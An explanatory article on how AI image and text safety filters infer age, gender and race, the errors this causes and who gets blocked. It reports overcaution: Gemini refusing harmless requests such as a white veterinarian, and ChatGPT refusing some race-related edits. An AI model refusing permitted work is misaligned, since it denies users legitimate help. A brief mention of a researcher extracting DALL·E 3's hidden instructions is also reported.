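# How AI safety filters infer race, gender and age, and who gets blocked

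## How a safety filter works and where a demographic guess enters

A safety filter is software that checks a prompt, an upload or an AI system's output against a content policy and then passes, changes or blocks it. Companies run these filters around their chatbots and image generators, and many platforms run them on user uploads. Some filters estimate the age, gender or race of the people shown because a rule depends on it. For example, a filter can't enforce a rule against animating photographs of children without some way of telling who is a child. Other filters have no such rule but still react to signs of gender or group, such as long hair or a dialect word, because those signs were associated with forbidden content in their training data. Both kinds make mistakes. A wrong estimate can deny an adult a harmless picture or leave the abuse of a child undetected.

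OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's image tools produce 4 billion pictures a week. At that volume, even a filter that wrongly stopped only one picture in a thousand would stop about four million a week.

### One request from start to finish

A woman might upload a photograph of herself and her nephew on a beach and ask for a 1970s postcard with other bathers in the background. In the recent generator described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model compares the words of her request with the content policy before any image is generated, and refuses the request if they violate it. A blocklist is a cruder check, a list of words that trigger the filter whenever they appear. OpenAI used blocklists alongside trained classifiers in its video generator Sora (*Sora System Card*, 2024).

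A second model, the monitor, then reads the uploaded photograph and the text together, because a harmless portrait and a harmless phrase ("take off the coat") can combine into a forbidden edit. For Sora, OpenAI also compared uploads with known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). This comparison doesn't require a guess about anyone, because it recognises only material that someone has already identified. A classifier that looks for new CSAM has to judge material that no one has identified yet.

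The model then either draws the postcard or refuses. Google's documentation for its Gemini image models distinguishes a refusal, which is an ordinary text reply from the model, from a filter block, which returns a code for the reason. The two may look much the same to the woman on the beach, but they have different causes. A refusal results from the model's training, while a block comes from a separate filter with settings that an operator can change.

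Finally, the monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it. With Sora, OpenAI scanned two frames for every second of video and blocked any video it judged unsafe.

Besides passing or blocking a request, a system may rewrite it. Sora's software reworded prompts before they reached the model, removing the names of public figures and "grounding people with specific attributes". OpenAI did not say which attributes, so rewriting is another point where a gender or skin colour could enter a request that mentioned neither. A newer method trains the generator itself to turn a forbidden request into a permitted one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the mode with this training produced forbidden images in 6.7% of attempts on deliberately provocative prompts, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode.

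The layers overlapped in the same test. In standard mode, an automated grader judged that 685 of 3,112 images violated policy. The image layer alone would have caught 598 of them and the prompt layer alone 529. Together they caught 658 and missed 27. Adding layers also increases false alarms, because a harmless request has to pass every layer, but OpenAI did not publish how many harmless images these layers blocked.

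The share of prompts that the filters block also varies by subject. When OpenAI tested the larger Images 2.5 model with hostile prompts about hate, 87.7% ended in a safe picture and the filters blocked 11.9%. With sexual prompts, 10.4% ended in a safe picture and the filters blocked 89.1%. So the filters block most of the hostile prompts in the one subject where the apparent age of a body, and often its apparent gender, decides what the policy allows.

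### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier usually gives a score, often between 0 and 1, and the filter acts when the score is above a set threshold. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, the documentation for an image generator that the company offers to developers, includes a sample response in which a picture scores 0.1 for pornography and 0.2 for violence and passes the filter. Some scores aren't used for filtering, such as the one Google computes for health content.

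A demographic guess can change a filter's threshold without changing the content's score. OpenAI applied stricter thresholds for sexual, violent and self-harm content when its classifier found that a text prompt for Sora referred to a minor. Suppose the threshold for sexual content is 0.5 for adults and 0.2 for apparent minors (these numbers are invented). A picture of a swimmer that scores 0.3 would pass if the age classifier estimated that the swimmer was 19, but the filter would block it if the estimate was 17. The user would see a message about sexual content that didn't mention that the block depended on an age estimate.

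The usual error measures are easiest to see in a table of counts. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 uploads, of which 100 are actually harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Blocking content that the policy allows, such as these 45 harmless items, is called overblocking.

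Precision depends heavily on how common harmful material is. If the same filter receives the same 900 harmless uploads but only 10 harmful ones, it catches 8 of the harmful ones and still flags 45 harmless ones, so its precision falls to 15%. Precision measured on a test set full of abuse is therefore a poor estimate of precision on a platform where almost all uploads are harmless.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) is unusual in reporting both rates. Of its six content categories, self-harm had the highest recall, at 99.7%, and also the highest rate of false alarms. The filters let through 94.6% of benign content in that category and blocked the other 5.4%.

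None of those figures is broken down by who appears in the picture, so they can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that half of the 900 harmless uploads in the table show women and half show men, and that 36 of the 45 false alarms are pictures of women. The false positive rate is then 8% for pictures of women and 2% for pictures of men, although the overall rate is 5%.

### Three ways in for a demographic guess

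Some rules cannot work without a demographic guess. OpenAI rejected requests to animate an uploaded photograph if Sora's under-18 classifier classified the person in it as a minor, even if that person was a 24-year-old with a young face. Some detectors of child abuse imagery also rely on an age estimate. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes systems that combine a nudity detector with an age estimator and infer abuse from the two results together. The alternative is to train a single model on real abuse images, which can detect cases where the child's face is out of view. That model must also distinguish children from adults in some way, but it has no separate age estimate that an engineer could inspect.

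Other filters were not built to guess demographics but have learned a proxy, a feature that correlates with a demographic attribute and can stand in for it. OpenAI runs a moderation model that other developers use to screen text and images. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) says that the model may be biased towards certain demographic attributes because the training data are. If hateful sentences in the training data often name a minority, the name itself can start to raise the score. To counter this, OpenAI used artificial sentences on the pattern "[subject] is selfish", which counted as hateful if the subject was a real group such as Latinos and safe if it was a random object such as "black blanket". From these examples, the model learns not to treat the word "black" as evidence of hate.

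Adding 69,000 such examples to an earlier version of the filter raised its average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds and where a perfect classifier scores 1. This is stronger evidence that the filter got better at detecting hate than that it became less biased. OpenAI says the examples reduced bias "to some degree" but gives no figure.

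A demographic guess can also come in after the filter has classified images, as a label for testing whether it treats groups alike. OpenAI (2026) included a section on demographic performance in the model card (a public record of how a developer built and tested a model) for its CSAM image classifier. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the card gives results by estimated age, race and sex, and that the classifier caught a markedly smaller share of the abuse images tagged as Black. The race tags are used to sort the test results and play no part in defining abuse.

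Confusing test labels, learned proxies and explicit rules leads to wrong conclusions and wrong repairs. OpenAI sorted abuse images by race, but that doesn't mean its classifier flags by race. Deleting the race tags would leave the classifier unchanged and hide the gap between groups. A filter can also learn a proxy for race without a separate race classifier, so the absence of one doesn't show that race plays no part. If a filter's rule protects minors, it shouldn't be retrained to ignore age; the dispute is over how accurate the age estimate is and whether the rule's benefits justify its errors. Mistakes also have different effects. A wrong guess under an age rule affects a particular request, while a wrong label in a test blocks nobody but makes the comparison between groups less accurate.

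All three can apply to a single classifier. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that age prediction models may systematically underestimate the age of people from certain racial groups. Sora's rule concerned only age, but if features correlated with race lower the age estimate, adults in the affected group will have more requests blocked than other adults. OpenAI cannot find out how many more without sorting test pictures by race.

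### Whose attribute, and according to whom

In the postcard request, the woman is the user, she and her nephew are real people in the uploaded photograph, and the bathers behind them are invented. A filter may assess any of these people, and the results can differ. For Sora 2, OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to users it believed were under 18 and, separately, even stricter ones to anything made from an upload in which its classifiers detected a possible minor. Under these rules, the woman would count as an adult user, but her request would still face the stricter upload thresholds if the classifiers detected her nephew as a possible minor.

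A safety filter can also judge the age of people in AI-generated images. Google lets developers restrict its image generator to adults, and the software then filters out generated pictures of children. Because the people in these pictures are invented and have no actual age, the filter can only judge whether they look like adults. If it wrongly blocks a picture, the user who requested it is the one affected.

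With text, the people affected can also include the group it mentions. If a filter blocks a leaflet about breast cancer among Black women because of the words "breast" and "Black", the clinic that wrote it and the women it was for lose out, although the filter assessed none of them. Recognising that a text names a group is also different from guessing that a person belongs to it. OpenAI's moderation model has to recognise when a text names a group, because its hate category covers attacks based on race, gender and several other attributes.

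Whether a guess counts as wrong depends on what it is checked against. A recorded attribute appears in a document, such as the date of birth in a passport. A self-identified attribute is what people say about themselves. A perceived attribute is what an observer assigns. An attribute classifier, a model that sorts people into age bands, genders or races, can only produce perceived attributes. Age can normally be checked against a record. For gender and race, an error rate means little unless its publisher says which kind of attribute was used as the correct answer.

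*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which adds labels for people to a very large collection of web images, says that an image yields only perceived gender. A system that relies on perceived gender can misgender people, which the paper counts as a direct harm. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) says that race and ethnicity "can never be inferred from images", so it refers to skin tone and gender presentation instead. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since the LAION labels record how a person looks to others, not who the person is. Looks may be the right thing to measure for a filter, because one that blocks people for appearing Black or female does so however they identify.

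Observers agree fairly well about how people look. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), four annotators labelled the gender and race of people in generated pictures, such as nurses and chief executives. Their agreement was 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because these people were invented, the labels could not be checked against an actual gender or race. When observers label real people, high agreement may only mean that they share a stereotype.

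Testers can avoid guessing people's demographics by asking them. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 images of 1,981 consenting people from 81 countries and areas, along with their self-reported pronouns, ancestry and age. They object to the common practice of guessing race and gender from pictures, because wrong guesses can hurt the people pictured and make any analysis based on those guesses unreliable. A company that tests its filter on abuse images or strangers' uploads can rarely ask the people in them.

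### What companies have made public

Age is the best documented of the three attributes. OpenAI and Google both describe filters that act on estimated age, and OpenAI has also used it in testing. For gender, the public record includes nudity detectors with separate labels for female and male bodies, research on learned proxies, and tests by estimated sex. For race, the evidence concerns learned proxies and later testing. Rodriguez and colleagues point to years of findings on demographic disparities in text moderation and image filtering.

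Filters that block based on an explicit guess of someone's race are hardly documented. Google's published list of filter categories includes children, celebrities and the presence of a face, but not race or gender. This is some evidence that Google has no such rule, though it says it doesn't disclose the scores of some internal filters.

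## Filters whose rules depend on age, gender or race

Most documented rules of this kind depend on the age of either the people in a picture or the user. Gender matters mainly in nudity rules, which treat a woman's chest differently from a man's. The documented rules about race apply to text, so the software looks for the name of a group in a post or prompt instead of analyzing a face.

### The age of people in pictures

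Sora's under-18 classifier judged whether each uploaded picture showed someone under 18 and whether it was realistic. OpenAI wanted to reject realistic images of children but allow cartoons, animations and sketches of them if they were not sexual. In OpenAI's own test, the classifier wrongly flagged almost a third of the fictitious children as real.

OpenAI adapted this classifier for the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) lists three possible labels for an uploaded picture: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, and photorealistic child. If an adult and a child appear together, the classifier should return "child", and OpenAI tuned it to do the same in borderline cases. At launch, ChatGPT did not allow edits to photographs of children. It would have refused the woman who wanted a postcard of herself and her nephew, because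 his presence would have led the classifier to label the whole picture "child".

The same tool would draw a photorealistic image of an invented child from a text description, subject to the usual content rules, so the ban specifically protected photographs of real children. OpenAI also tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who are minors. A public figure's age can be inferred from the name in the prompt and checked against public records.

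OpenAI said the editing ban applied at launch and that it would reconsider the rule. OpenAI was loosening other image rules at the time, but The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that the company kept special protections for minors.

For video, OpenAI moved from rejecting photographs of children to restricting what users could make from them. OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025 with limits on any upload that showed a photorealistic person. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes a later rule that let users animate photographs of family and friends after declaring that everyone pictured had consented. The rule applied stricter moderation to pictures with "kids and young-looking persons" than to other pictures of people.

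The words "young-looking" changed what counted as a mistake. Under the 2024 rule, the classifier made an error if Sora rejected a photograph of a 24-year-old with a young face. Under the later rule, the filter could restrict her without misjudging her appearance, because looking young was enough. The rule did not last long. OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on April 26, 2026, and scheduled developer access to end on September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

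OpenAI has published less about how its newer image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.5, handles age. It mentions several sets of tests for high-risk categories involving minors, but it does not mention a separate age classifier or say whether the ban on editing photographs of children still holds. It also gives no error rate for the monitor's judgments about age, although it gave error rates for the three labels of 2025.

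Google gives developers more choice. Imagen's setting for people can allow adults only, people of all ages, or no people. Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists this setting separately from the one that controls how strictly the filter treats harmful content, so loosening the harm filter does not also allow images of children.

Google's video generator, Veo, has tighter rules, which depend on where the developer works and what they upload. The table combines the Imagen defaults with the Veo rules from Google's developer guide, *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*, and its *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* for Veo on the company's business platform.

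| Google product and task | Rule on children |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | All ages by default, and the developer can restrict this |
| Most other Imagen models | Adults only by default |
| Veo 3.1 in the Gemini API, video from text | All ages in most regions |
| Veo 3.1 in the Gemini API, video from an image | Adults only |
| Veo 3.1 in the Gemini API, in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa | Adults only for every task |
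| Veo on the business platform | Children only if the developer selects "all ages" and Google has put the project on an allowlist |

The child filter can block a prompt that asks for a child or a generated picture that shows one. For its Gemini image models, Google assigns a different code to each case, so developers can tell whether the prompt or the picture caused the block.

Users can easily mistake a block under such a rule for a wrong guess. *Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports a "child safety false positive" for a family advertisement. The picture, generated by Google's own image model, showed a grandfather and grandson on a forest path, and the advertisement's makers had selected "all ages". For video made from an image, the Gemini API permits only adults, and the business platform also requires a place on the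 allowlist. The filter had correctly detected a child, so a more accurate age classifier would have blocked the same advertisement.

In *Request allowlist access for Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a documentary team that ran into the same block asked Google to exempt its project. Archive photographs are difficult for any such rule because a person shown as a child may now be 60.

A developer can also get an age guess without a rule attached. Civitai, a site where people share image-generation models, offers this through its interface for developers. Civitai's *Age classification* describes a tool that reports whether and where minors appear in a file. The developer then decides whether to block the file, send it to a human reviewer or ignore the result.

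### The age of the user

In January 2026, OpenAI launched a system that estimates the age of ChatGPT's users. The signals it listed were how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the person has given. If the estimate is uncertain, the system treats the user as under 18. A 15-year-old who enters a false birth date may still get the teenage version, and so may an adult whose habits resemble a teenager's.

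According to *ChatGPT adds age prediction feature to limit sensitive content for minors*, once the system flags an account as possibly a minor's, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, and viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour. It also limits sexual, romantic or violent role play, and content tied to extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming. OpenAI had already added protections against self-harm and extremist content to its March 2025 image generator for people it believed to be under 18.

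An adult can check whether these safeguards apply, and start an appeal, under "Settings" and then "Account". eWeek's *ChatGPT’s New Age Detection System Includes ‘Selfie’ Verification* explains that the user sends a selfie to Persona, an outside company that verifies identities. Unless the user also shows a document with their date of birth, the appeal replaces an age estimate based on behaviour with one based on their face. This helps adults whose behaviour made them seem younger, but it helps less if they also look young, and not at all if they are unwilling to give a company a picture of their face.

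A wrong guess about a photograph usually affects only one request, but if the filter is wrong about the user, every conversation is affected until the user appeals. Users can see the guess about them in their settings and contest it. When Veo blocks a picture, Google's error message asks for feedback from the developer but includes no way to prove the age of the person shown.

### Gender in nudity labels

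Many platforms buy their nudity classifier from a supplier, whose labels determine which distinctions the platform can make. One supplier, Hive, defines its labels in *Visual Moderation*. Its broadest label for explicit pictures includes female nipples, while a shirtless man receives the milder label "suggestive". The label for a picture of a bare chest can therefore depend on the gender that the model assigns.

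Two other widely used classifiers make a similar distinction. Amazon sells Rekognition, an image-analysis service, and NudeNet is a free nudity detector.

| Classifier | Woman's bare chest | Man's bare chest |
|---|---|---|
| Hive | Explicit | Suggestive |
| Amazon Rekognition | "Exposed Female Nipple", a kind of explicit nudity | "Exposed Male Nipple", a kind of non-explicit nudity |
| NudeNet | "Female breast exposed" | "Male breast exposed" |

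NudeNet doesn't rank its labels by severity, so developers who use it decide which labels to block. It also labels faces as male or female, which makes the gender guess unusually easy to see.

Some of Hive's clothing labels depend on the wearer's gender as well as the garment. Hive does not apply its "female swimwear" label to a man in a bikini, or its label for panties to a man in women's underwear. But its labels for miniskirts and negligees apply to anyone who wears one.

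These definitions can produce odd results when a platform combines them. Hive's example rule for platforms that tolerate swimwear allows a picture that scores above 0.9 on both "suggestive" and "female swimwear", and flags any other picture that scores above 0.9 on "suggestive". Taken literally, this rule allows a woman in a bikini but flags a man in swimming trunks, because a shirtless man counts as suggestive and can't qualify for the exception. The platform could add a second exception for Hive's "shirtless male" label. A man in a woman's one-piece swimsuit still wouldn't qualify for either exception, since he is neither shirtless nor, under Hive's definition, wearing female swimwear.

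Hive notes that many customers don't use these narrow labels. Customers who use the broad explicit label still rely on a gender guess, because its definition includes female nipples but not male ones.

The nudity labels also depend on age. Hive classifies unclothed babies and toddlers as clean, and its detailed labels for breasts and genitals exclude bodies that clearly belong to minors. A low score on those labels can mean either that a picture contains no nudity or that it shows a naked child, so a platform needs a separate detector to tell the difference.

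### A bare chest of unclear gender

A rule that treats bare chests differently for men and women can't be applied to a photograph until a person or a model decides the subject's gender. People who look at the same photograph may disagree about whether it shows a man or a woman.

Hive's model scores each group of labels independently, so the picture could score 0.6 on "female nudity" and 0.7 on "shirtless male" (these numbers are invented). A platform that blocks female nudity above 0.9 would allow the picture, while one that blocks it above 0.5 would stop the picture, even though "shirtless male" scored higher. Whether the rule treats the person as a woman therefore depends on the threshold, which the platform may have chosen with other kinds of pictures in mind.

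OpenAI openly made this kind of choice when it set its classifier to treat people of ambiguous age as children. It had a clear reason, since mistakenly editing a real child's photograph could do far more harm than refusing to edit an adult's. The case for a default is weaker with gender. A platform might block every ambiguous chest because its advertisers object to female nudity, but the people blocked would be flat-chested women, men with breast tissue, and transgender and non-binary people. If it allowed every ambiguous chest, it would sometimes show images that its own rule forbids.

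Knowing the gender of the person in a photograph may not be enough to apply a nudity rule, because the rule may concern the body and not the identity. A transgender man who has not had chest surgery, for example, may have breasts. Hive's breast label includes people who have both breasts and male genitalia, so anatomy decides in that case, but its swimwear label depends on whether the wearer is male or female. If a photograph shows a face as well as a bare torso, hair or make-up can affect the score, even though neither is part of any nudity rule.

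In January 2023 the Oversight Board, a body that Instagram's owner, Meta, set up to review its content decisions, ruled on two Instagram posts by an American couple who identify as transgender and non-binary. Both pictures showed the couple bare-chested with their nipples covered, and the captions discussed transgender healthcare and raised money for one partner's chest surgery. Meta removed the posts under its rule against sexual solicitation after automated systems flagged them and users reported them. It later called the removals a mistake and restored the posts.

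The Board overturned the original removals and criticised the nudity rule behind them. The rule divided bodies into male and female, so reviewers had to judge a stranger's sex and gender quickly from a picture. The Board considered this impractical for a platform of Instagram's size. It asked Meta to study how changing the rule would affect human rights, and then to replace the rule with clear criteria that do not discriminate by sex or gender.

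The case is better evidence that the rule is hard to apply than that software often misreads gender, because the couple had covered their nipples and human reviewers took part in the decisions. Meta welcomed the ruling and pointed out that it had already restored the posts. But in 2024 its published nudity standard still restricted uncovered female nipples, with exceptions for breastfeeding, surgery and protest, among others, and had no matching restriction for men.

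### Groups named in text

Until 2020, Facebook's hate speech detection software gave insults to white people or men the same weight as insults to Black people or women. That December, *The Washington Post* reported from internal documents that the company was changing this. The new system had to identify both the attack and the group it targeted. It gave priority to slurs against Black people, Muslims, people of more than one race, LGBTQ people and Jews. Contemptuous remarks about white people, men and Americans still broke the rules, and users could report them, but the software no longer deleted them. Facebook estimated that it was deleting about 10,000 fewer posts a day as a result.

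The argument for the change is that the same words can do more harm to a group that already faces violence or exclusion, and that automatic deletion should target the most harmful posts. The objection is that two people who suffer the same insult get different protection because of their race or gender. Meta has since reduced automatic deletion more widely. In January 2025 it announced that its software would focus on severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and would act on less severe ones only after someone reported them.

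Image generators have a different problem, because they must depict someone even when a prompt such as "a doctor" names no group. OpenAI first intervened in July 2022 by adjusting DALL·E 2 to vary the people in such pictures (Popular AI, 2026, *ChatGPT image bias*). For DALL·E 3, the company used ChatGPT to rewrite prompts before they reached the image generator, and ChatGPT could add people's race and gender if the user hadn't specified them.

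OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) attributes these rewrites to an early trial in which the people in the generated pictures were mostly white, young and female. One person's description could also affect how the generator drew another. When a prompt put a female violinist of no stated race beside an Asian guitarist, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but calling the guitarist African did not have this effect.

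ChatGPT judged whether a description was missing and then chose one, without inferring anyone's race in the process. According to Popular AI, instructions that the researcher Derek Leben extracted in December 2023 directed ChatGPT to specify gender and ancestry and to give different ancestries equal probability. With five ancestries on the list, each would appear in about a fifth of the pictures, whether the scene was a street in London or a village in rural Japan. The instruction was gone a month later.

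OpenAI acknowledged that automatic rewriting could change a prompt's meaning. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. The company also scored how closely different rewriting methods followed its aims, though it considered the scores useful only for comparison. Basic instructions scored 60.8, improved instructions 64.0, and improved instructions with a second rewriting model up to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the improved instructions alone, partly because a second model would have made users wait longer.

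Users noticed the additions. Popular AI describes a January 2024 complaint from a developer who had asked for a child named Kate making pizza with friends. In the rewritten prompt, the children were Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. The developer asked whether ethnicity could be left unspecified.

With the March 2025 generator, OpenAI gave more weight to the image model's own defaults and to users' explicit instructions. OpenAI compared it with DALL·E 3 on prompts that described one person without naming a race, and the share of people whom the test classed as white fell from 90% to 67%. For prompts where history or the wording fixes who should appear, such as "the founding fathers", the match with the expected group rose from 92% to 97%. OpenAI's interface for developers still revises image prompts automatically, but Popular AI notes that it also returns the revised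 text, so a developer can read what the software added.

OpenAI also relaxed some refusals that involved race. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, said in March 2025 that ChatGPT had refused requests such as making a person's eyes look more Asian. She said these refusals implied that the feature itself was offensive. The Decoder describes the new guidelines as an attempt to remove such unintended value judgments.

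Google's chatbot Gemini had received much more criticism a year earlier, in February 2024, when users found that it drew racially varied people in historical scenes where they made no sense and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. According to Popular AI's summary, Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for cases where a range was wrong, and that the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Google said that a request for a white veterinarian with a dog, for example, should have worked.

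Google's account describes a model that had learned to treat ordinary prompts as sensitive, not a rule against pictures of white people. The word "white" may have been one of the signs the model reacted to. By that account, the model itself was overcautious, and no separate race filter was involved. Google began to restore pictures of people in August 2024, first for paying users and with a newer image model, but Gemini still would not draw children or photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

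## How often guesses about gender, race and age are wrong

Recent face classifiers get gender right in about 97% of clear portraits, and race in about 90% when they choose between only four groups. Age estimates for teenagers and young adults are typically two or three years off, which is enough to classify a 16-year-old as an adult. Accuracy drops on ordinary pictures, where a face may be blurred, turned away or out of view. The figures also depend on what the tester counts as the right answer, since a date of birth, a person's own account and a stranger's impression can differ.

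### Gender from faces

The best-known test is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They ran gender classifiers from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They checked the results against their own labels, which marked each politician as male or female based on name, title and appearance. They grouped the faces by skin tone instead of race. IBM's classifier was right about 88% of the time overall, but it misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and only 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men.

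Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported a retest in 2019. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and IBM's to 17.0%. Amazon's classifier, which was not in the original test, misclassified 31.4% of them. So a company could fix most of the problem within about a year, but a customer couldn't assume that its supplier had done so. McIlroy-Young argues in *The Folly of AI for Age Verification* (2025) that this is still true. Balanced training pictures are the best known remedy, but they are expensive, and many systems still fail such tests.

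A model trained on equal numbers of men and women can still be better at recognising one gender than the other. For the 2019 essay *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images*, Pew Research Center researchers trained eight models, each on a different set of pictures with as many women as men. They tested all eight on the same mixture of images. The model trained on the most varied pictures was right 87% of the time, and the others between 74% and 82%. Six models were better at recognising men and two at recognising women, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. They warned that a model with 76% accuracy overall might be right about 93% of men and only 60% of women.

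All of these tests assume that everyone is visibly a man or a woman. In 2019, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Jed Brubaker tested four commercial services without that assumption. They used 2,450 Instagram portraits with hashtags such as #woman, #transman and #nonbinary, and treated the hashtags as the correct labels.

| Hashtag group | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Women | 98.3% |
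| Men | 97.6% |
| Trans women | 87.3% |
| Trans men | 70.5% |
| Non-binary, agender and genderqueer people | 0% |

More training pictures would not have changed the last figure, because the services were designed to answer only "male" or "female".

Accuracy is now high for clear portraits of other people. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested FairFace, a free tool that labels faces by gender, race and age, on the Chicago Face Database, a collection of studio portraits. FairFace labeled gender correctly 97% of the time.

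Vision-language models, which connect pictures with text, can guess gender without any training for that task. A tester compares a picture with two phrases, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and takes the closer match. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) tested three versions of CLIP, a popular vision-language model, on the photo collection that accompanies FairFace. All three scored above 98% on a measure called AUC. This means that, given one random photo of a woman and one of a man, the model gives the woman's photo the higher "woman" score more than 98 times in 100. The share of correct answers can be lower, because a classifier also needs a cutoff score for answering "woman", and a badly chosen cutoff causes errors even when the ranking is good.

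One of the three versions had extra training to even out its results across age and race. The two without the age training did as well or better in every age group, so training a classifier to be fairer doesn't always work.

*Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) explains that annotators labeled the 108,501 photographs in the FairFace collection by looking at them. A high score on FairFace therefore means that a model's guesses match strangers' impressions. The collection has only two gender labels, so it can't be used to check whether the gap that Scheuerman and his colleagues found has closed.

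These results are also hard to apply to nudity filters, because the tests used faces, while a label such as "female breast exposed" may depend on a torso with no face in view. A photograph of a flat-chested woman from the neck down is harder to classify than a studio portrait, so accuracy is probably below 97% for such images.

### Race from faces

There is no agreed list of races for a classifier to choose from. UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 face pictures, uses five labels: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Other. The benchmark *FairLens* (2026) kept these labels when it used the pictures to test vision-language models. FairFace has seven labels, which separate East Asian from Southeast Asian people and include Latino and Middle Eastern. A Lebanese woman would be "Middle Eastern" in FairFace and might be "Other" in UTKFace. US government statistics counted her as white until a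 2024 revision gave Middle Eastern and North African people their own category. A classifier trained on one of these schemes and tested on another would be marked wrong about her simply because the labels differ.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the largest public tests of face software, avoids racial labels in much of its work on age. It sorts faces by country of birth, which it can take from immigration records. Hanaoka (2025) calls this a proxy for ethnicity in *FATE*, a presentation of these tests, and shows how rough it is. Nigeria alone includes Hausa people (30% of the population), Yoruba (15.5%), Igbo (15.2%) and many smaller groups, and NIST combines Nigeria with other West African countries. Country of birth is at least documented, but it doesn't determine how someone looks. A white Kenyan, for example, would count as East African in these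 results.

The number of groups also affects the error rate. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* reports that the FairFace classifier got race right for about 90% of the Chicago portraits when it sorted them into four groups. If a classifier often mistakes Southeast Asian faces for East Asian ones, those mistakes count as correct once the two groups are merged. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the same tool would do with all seven of its groups.

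Even so, the error rate for race, about 10%, is roughly three times the rate for gender on the same portraits. The human annotators in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* also agreed less about race than about gender. Few filters are documented to act on an explicit guess of race, so errors of this size matter mainly when a company uses race labels to check whether its filter treats groups alike.

### Race and gender from names and writing

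A text filter has no face to look at, but a name or a way of writing can also suggest a person's race or gender. In the United States, a common way to estimate race combines surname and address. Census tables show how people with a given surname describe their race, and how many members of each group live in a given neighbourhood. The method multiplies two shares for each group:

probability of the group ∝ (share of people with the surname who belong to the group) × (share of the group's members who live in the neighbourhood)

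It then scales the results to add up to 100%. In the 2010 census, about 71% of Americans called Smith were white and 23% were Black. Suppose a neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 100,000 white Americans and 10 in every 100,000 Black Americans (these numbers are invented). Without the smaller groups, the weights are 0.71 × 1 = 0.71 for white and 0.23 × 10 = 2.3 for Black, so a Smith who lives there has a 76% chance of being Black. If the two neighbourhood numbers were reversed, a Smith who lives there would have a 97% chance of being white.

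These probabilities can give good estimates for large groups, because 24% of the Smiths in the first neighbourhood are still counted as white. But if a tool gives each person only the most likely label, it marks every Smith in the first neighbourhood as Black and every Smith in the second as white. It then mislabels people who live where their group is a minority, such as a Black family in a mostly white suburb.

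Tools that guess gender usually look up the first name. This works for "Elizabeth" but not for "Andrea", which is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in the United States. Chinese names lose information when written in the Latin alphabet, since characters with different gender associations can have the same spelling.

Jeffrey Lockhart, Molly King and Christin Munsch measured such errors in 2023 by surveying scholars published in sociology, economics and communication journals about their gender and race or ethnicity. They compared the answers of 19,924 scholars with the output of four tools for gender and four for race or ethnicity. The tools made substantially more mistakes about some groups than others. For example, a gender tool with only two categories can't correctly classify a non-binary scholar. The overall error rates may not apply to the users of an image generator, because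 the survey covered only published scholars. The differences between groups are more likely to carry over, because they come from differences in naming customs.

Writing style is a weaker clue, especially in short messages. In 2011, John Burger and colleagues tried to guess Twitter users' gender from their posts, and checked the guesses against blog profiles the users had linked to. The guesses were right about 68% of the time from a single tweet and about 76% from all of a user's tweets. Always guessing "woman" would have been right for 55% of these users. In 2018, Daniel Preoţiuc-Pietro and Lyle Ungar reported an AUC of up to 0.884 for models that used many posts to predict the race Twitter users had given in a survey. Current language models may do better, but a filter that checks one prompt at a time has less text to go on than either study had for a whole account.

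### Age from faces

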